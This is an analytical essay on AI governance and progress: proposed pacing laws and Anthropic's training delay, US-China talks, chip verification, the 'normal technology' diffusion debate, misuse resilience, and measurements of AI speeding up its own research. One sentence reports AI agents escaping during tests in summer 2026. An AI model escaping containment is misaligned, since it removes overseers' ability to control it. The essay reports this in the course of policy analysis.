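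On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

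Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic doesn't adopt the longer, ninety-day wait by itself because that could use up its whole lead, while a law would make its American rivals wait too.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day delay is hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. METR's time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, and 14 days is about an eighth of that. A delay of 60 to 90 days would be more than half, though researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei rejects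 a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe systems.

Even so, Anthropic delayed more than the simplest version of the table predicts. A company may care about safety for its own sake, or gain something by showing that it does. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to think the company had given up its lead. Amodei says that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals then copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic has this influence, but he thinks that its own standards are far too low and that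 its success also makes others race harder.

### What governments have put in writing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, China published a list of results that included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House also announced the channel (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

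The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Two years earlier, the two governments had put a narrower promise in writing, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

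On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No other government has signed it, but Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised in writing to limit the AI that its companies build, or to let the other side inspect those companies. The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963 more than the treaty of 1968, though it arrived much sooner, less than four years after ChatGPT. It could be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and both governments had to work out quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack, but it gives neither government a reason to stop racing.

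### Slowing down without locking in the leaders

A slowdown could also keep the present leaders in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning it and shouldn't decide how fast everyone goes. This objection is close to the charge of regulatory capture, and a law enforced by an independent agency would answer part of it.

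The problem is harder between countries. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and he says coordinated pacing would preserve America's lead. To China, this proposal may look much like the Baruch Plan, which Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. China has more to lose by accepting an agreement that keeps it in second place than by refusing one. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants.

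The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries will sometimes accept an unequal agreement if they get something in return. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", follows this model. Countries that regulate dangerous AI would share the benefits of AI and withhold the necessary chips from countries that refused to join. China is much better placed to refuse than most of the countries that gave up the bomb, since it already makes advanced models and some of its own chips.

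### Monitoring chips instead of uranium

Any such agreement needs something inspectors can count. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that chips are the best candidate because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In some ways, chips would be easier to monitor than uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, an amount a person could hide in the boot of a car. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide from satellites or the power company.

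In other ways, AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Chips give off no radiation, and the same chips can train dangerous models or run harmless services, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips are being used for. Limits on chips or computing power also go out of date as developers learn to train equally good models with less, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little.

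The sharpest difference from nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied. Anyone who obtains its weights can copy them at almost no cost and run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) concludes that treaties like those for nuclear weapons may be too slow. But Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods before they need them. Those methods would cover training but not theft. Anthropic said that one of its main reasons for the six-week delay was to better protect its next model's weights.

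## How slowly new technology spreads: from electricity to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI doesn't call for remedies as drastic as treaties and chip inspections. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations are slow to put any new technology to use.

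They also argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. If they are right, a law that takes effect three years after a new model's release may still be early, because few people will be using the model for anything important. Oversight would then need to keep pace with adoption rather than with the growth in capability that METR's time horizons measure.

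### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting law firms in general to use the tool.

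In slides for a World Bank conference, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists what slows each stage and how to measure it.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A product has to be reliable as well as capable | Studies of how much it helps users |
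| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Services tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two kinds of AI to explain the problem of reliability. AlphaZero, which learns games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human within hours. Self-driving cars have taken about twenty years, because developers had to show that each version was reliable on real roads before they could safely add more cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important uses of AI to develop the way self-driving cars have. On this view, the pace of adoption also limits the pace of invention, because developers need experience from real use to improve the next version.

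Adoption can be slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Adoption has been even slower in American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

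Radiology shows the risk of judging a job by one of its tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that nobody has explained the projected growth by identifying an ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

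### Forty years to electrify the factory

The main precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had spread widely while productivity had hardly improved. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

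Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about a quarter in 1909, half around 1920, and nearly 80 percent by 1929.

The benefits took even longer to arrive than the motors, because owners had built their factories for steam. One large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners built these factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. The shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working, and a fault could stop a whole department.

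Many of the first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the building, so they saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so engineers could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange the machines in the order of the work.

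Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of this difference. This is a correlation, and other things also changed in the 1920s, but it fits what engineers at the time reported from redesigned factories.

Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked and were expensive to knock down. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only in the 1910s and 1920s, and architects had to learn how to design factories for it. New and fast-growing industries electrified first, partly because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

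For AI, the closest equivalent to a share of factory power is the share of work hours spent using it. Narayanan's slides cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Electricity supplied a similar share of factory power in 1899, seventeen years after Edison's power station opened. Generative AI reached that level 21 months after ChatGPT's release, about ten times faster. The comparison is crude because time spent using a chatbot doesn't measure how much work the chatbot does. It does suggest that AI's early spread was unusually fast, but it doesn't show how long the redesign will take, which was the slow part for electricity.

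### Many users, shallow use

Judged by the number of people using it, AI appears to be spreading very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

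Most people who use AI do not use it every day. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies*, 62 percent of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI at work or at home. Nearly nine in ten of these users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 15 percent of everyone surveyed. Gallup found a similar pattern among American employees in the third quarter of 2026, when 53 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily.

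Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three parts or fewer. Fortune reported that the Census figure had risen to a quarter of firms by December 2026.

The share of firms using AI understates how common AI is, because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with thirty thousand. The 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent with the roughly 41 percent of individuals who reported using generative AI for work at about the same time. Weighting firms by size closes much of that gap. Some of the rest probably comes from people who use AI at work without any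 decision by their employer.

Measures of results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view the most. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match either, so some of the extra software may have been of little use.

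A simple model shows how so much extra code could lead to so few extra releases. Suppose that writing code makes up a share s of the work behind each release. AI makes that part k times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A 180 percent rise in coding activity makes k equal to 2.8, and a 30 percent rise in releases makes the whole expression equal to 1.3. Then s is about 0.36, so coding would be a little over a third of the work. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still need as long as before to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. The exact figures aren't reliable, because the model treats all coding activity as useful and 180 percent was the top of the range. But the model shows why making one task much faster can raise total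 output much less than expected, as happened when a large motor was put on the old shafts.

Some evidence points the other way. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas updated *What is the impact of AI on productivity* to say that revised national figures were showing signs of gains from AI, which earlier figures had not. Many things besides AI affect national figures, and Imas did not treat the matter as settled. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds that individuals seem to be using AI much more intensively than before, though it calls the evidence limited. Profits also don't measure what people gain from cheap or free services. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it.

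Some people have tried AI and decided against it, so slow adoption isn't always a delay. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects that calling AI normal makes its spread sound like inevitable progress, when people can refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But Narayanan advises governments to promote diffusion, so he may see a low adoption figure as evidence of a barrier they should remove, while Watters may see it as evidence of good judgement.

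### Software that needs no new wiring

Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors before anyone could use it. Anthropic (2025) points out that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they say it took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day.

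That last example can also support the other side. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT choose automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of these models rose dramatically, according to the guide. A barrier that had lasted almost a year disappeared because the company changed its product, and users didn't have to learn anything. Other barriers, such as laws on who may prescribe medicine, won't disappear so easily.

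AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at official tools that a hospital has to choose, buy and install, such as the sepsis predictor, but doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for the hospital. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The figures differ so much that the surveys probably asked about different doctors or different uses.

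Alexander and colleagues also object to measuring AI's importance by hours of use, because brief use can have large effects. They note that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in one conversation. They care most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. This is a good argument against measuring danger by national averages, but it doesn't show that the whole economy will change quickly.

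The most important difference from electricity may be that AI could do some of the adapting itself, whereas a motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect rapid diffusion think that very capable systems could fit themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own use. In the model above, AI would then speed up the other 64 percent of the work, and the limit of 56 percent would no longer apply. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, argues that the history of electricity may be a poor guide because earlier technologies helped people to think or act, while AI imitates thinking.

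So far, people do much of this adapting. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as John Deere, the tractor maker, to fit its models to their needs. Even if AI could do this work itself, some obstacles would remain, since a model can't give itself a medical licence or accept legal liability. But new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new industries were the first to build electric factories, and take customers from firms that don't change.

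### Dangers that need only one user

These delays don't protect anyone from a single criminal with a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Their case against drastic controls on misuse therefore rests on resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, rather than on slow diffusion.

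Kapoor and Narayanan take computer security as their model. When the internet brought worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people who reported flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some automatic testing tools have long found far more flaws than humans could. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. To guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

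The alternative, nonproliferation, tries to limit who can get dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would be brittle because it depends on one barrier. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and rivals can match the best models within months. To maintain the barrier, governments might have to license new models and ban companies from publishing weights. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences.

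The US government once tried to limit encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history shows that governments can overestimate a danger and miss a benefit. It is weaker evidence about AI, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that breaks into computers can be used directly against other people.

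The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested both approaches. Anthropic judged that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones and did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

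By then access was already widening. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards can't protect models whose weights anyone can download and alter, and in October Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the best ones in computer security.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes common an "adaptation buffer", which can be used to prepare for it. Glasswing combined restriction with preparation, since temporarily limiting access gave defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

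However, their own account of slow organisations is a problem for resilience. An attacker can use a new model on the day it is released, but a hospital has to learn about a software flaw, find someone who can repair it, test the repair and switch off equipment that patients may need. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Even if many repairs went unrecorded, AI was finding flaws far faster than people were fixing them. Schools, small firms and local governments will probably be slower than the organisations in Glasswing.

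AI might also help defenders write and test the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for such work, but they admit that the US government has done little of it. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that resilience alone will be ready in time.

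The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 count more directly against the claim that AI's risks come from deployment, because they happened during tests and did not require any customer to adopt the technology.

### What would prove either side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor write that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough would be no reason to disagree, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly. This is consistent, but only evidence about the use of AI can then count for or against their main claim. They also call the core of that claim almost tautological. Hardly anyone denies that a technology has to be used before it changes the economy, so the dispute is about how long that takes.

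Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records a test agreed in November 2025 between proponents of the normal-technology view and several authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both groups define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, at lower cost and higher speed. They agree that if companies develop and deploy such a system within ten years, the normal-technology view will have failed. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. If those years pass without it, their view will look much worse.

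In the same statement, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks wrong, because within little more than a year AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People chose many of those problems and checked the answers, so it is debatable whether AI worked independently, but both groups clearly expected slower progress.

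Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They think the best human forecasters are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this prediction is failing. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But in a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which was a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. If people are near a limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The next few contests should show whether it does, or whether it pulls ahead and the prediction fails.

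The most useful figures for the wider economy compare effort with results. If software releases start to rise as fast as coding activity, and the share of firms reporting higher profits climbs well above 37 percent within two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades will look too long. If METR's time horizons keep doubling until 2030 while those figures barely move, that will be evidence against the view that AI will install itself. Neither result would settle the question of misuse. To assess that risk, governments should measure how long hospitals, power companies and schools take to repair a flaw after AI finds it, and whether this is longer than the six or seven months before a downloadable model can exploit it.

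## What happens if AI speeds up its own development

AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. They can use it to help build the next model, which is the feature people most often cite when they say that AI has no precedent.

In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which is then even better at building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that the company has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in AI ability that could follow. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it was common in science fiction long before AI could write a working program.

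### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A model that writes code and runs experiments helps researchers find better training methods sooner. They use those methods to train a more capable model, which does a larger part of the next round of research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if each gain in AI raises research output more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one.

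Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes T months. Each doubling multiplies research output by r, and multiplies the work behind the next doubling by d. The nth doubling then takes

T × (d/r)^(n−1)

months. If r is larger than d, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If d is larger, each is slower. The table gives the number of months per doubling for two made-up cases, both starting at twelve months.

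| Doubling | Accelerating (r = 1.5, d = 1.2) | Fading (r = 1.2, d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 29.3 |
| First ten together | 54 | 399 |

Ten doublings take four and a half years in the accelerating case and 33 years in the fading one. In the accelerating case, even infinitely many doublings would take only five years. That is impossible in practice, so a limit such as the supply of chips would eventually have to lower r or raise d. The equation can describe how an explosion begins, but it can't be used to predict how far the explosion goes.

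Both cases also assume that a company adds nothing except better AI, but companies also keep buying chips and hiring people. If that raised research output by another 25 percent during each doubling in the fading case, output would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. This equals d, so every doubling would take twelve months. AI that helps with its own development can therefore improve at a fast and steady pace, even though the loop would fade if the company stopped increasing its spending.

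### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI's share is still small, but once it rivals the human share, total research effort would grow far faster.

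To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years, starting in 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

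If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would take the same course. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy would get as much thinking done in 31 hours as he actually did in thirteen days. The danger arises when technology speeds up but people and their institutions don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of their usual waking time.

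The second version is probably the better guide. Faster invention doesn't necessarily shorten each crisis, since Soviet ships would still have taken weeks to reach Cuba. It would bring more new weapons, and more disputes about them, each year. A government could handle some of this by hiring more officials and giving them separate problems, but one president would still have to make the decisions that can't be delegated. Computer security crises might become shorter, though, because AI agents can attack without having to move anything physically into place.

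Science would speed up unevenly too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. People might then be able to design a new pathogen on a computer well before anyone could test a vaccine on patients, although making the pathogen would also take laboratory work.

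### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

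METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests also cover only well-specified tasks and have little room left to measure improvement, since the best models already get most of the answers right.

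METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present speed-up, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so the period METR compared with the past year already included them. They can't by themselves explain a further speed-up that began a year later.

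The size of the effect surprised people who follow it closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The released models alone show one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace.

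### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

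The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

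At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Rapid progress appeals to investors, so Anthropic had a motive to say this, but false statements in such a filing can bring lawsuits and penalties.

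The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters more for oversight that the public was told in August that the threshold had not been reached, and three months later that it had. METR could contradict the company's account only because the company had let it see the private report.

### How much research OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, agents working without help in October completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

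The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presents the 46 percent as raising the prospect of faster AI development. But the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They probably keep the work they expect agents to fail at, so the figure probably overstates what agents can do. The rise since March, however, may understate how much agents have improved, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as agents get better.

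Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported in September that agents at OpenAI did three days' work for every day its researchers worked. But a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still decide what to study, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up or release a system.

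### From finished tasks to an explosion

Handing tasks to AI leads to an intelligence explosion only if the finished tasks speed up whole research projects, those projects speed up AI progress overall, and that progress keeps r above d. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. A July note from METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate that this led to about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5). The estimate assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, and that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Thomas Kwa, who did the analysis, says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

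A stricter assumption is that research requires code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double a researcher's output. But researchers would also have little use for eight times as much code, so either they are wasting most of it or extra code does substitute for some of the other work, for instance by letting them test many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

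Cotra works in the opposite direction, estimating how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes about four times as much labour and tripling it takes about nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easier ideas have also been running out faster. This is equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

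Other measurements are much lower. People in a May survey by METR (2026) said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by 3. METR gave reasons to think even these answers were too high. The survey came before the newest models and also covered people outside Anthropic, so both sets of figures could be right. But if researchers at Anthropic are getting twice as much done rather than ten times as much, either labour matters more than Cotra assumes or AI explains less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

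Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's public figures show a faster pace in one period than in another, but they don't show whether the acceleration compounds. The same pattern would appear if a very good tool raised everyone's output once and the gains then slowly faded.

In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but thinks that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies may need better AI just to keep their present pace. This is the fading case with added spending. He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's data from unreleased models contradicted this less than six weeks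 later. His main estimate could still be right, since AI can double the pace of research for a while without sustaining it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding favours Cotra. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the best evidence anyone has on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and neither Cotra nor Naam has seen it.

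Arvind Narayanan is also sceptical of an explosion. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption holds back invention. If so, it would also slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI. The argument is stronger for products such as self-driving cars than for AI that does AI research, because a company that uses its own AI for research is its own customer and can watch the results every day.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly. Williams sympathises with them, but observes that their best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of self-improvement, not its direction. This is a large concession for oversight, because institutions that need three years to pass a law would have trouble with a much milder acceleration than the one Cotra fears.

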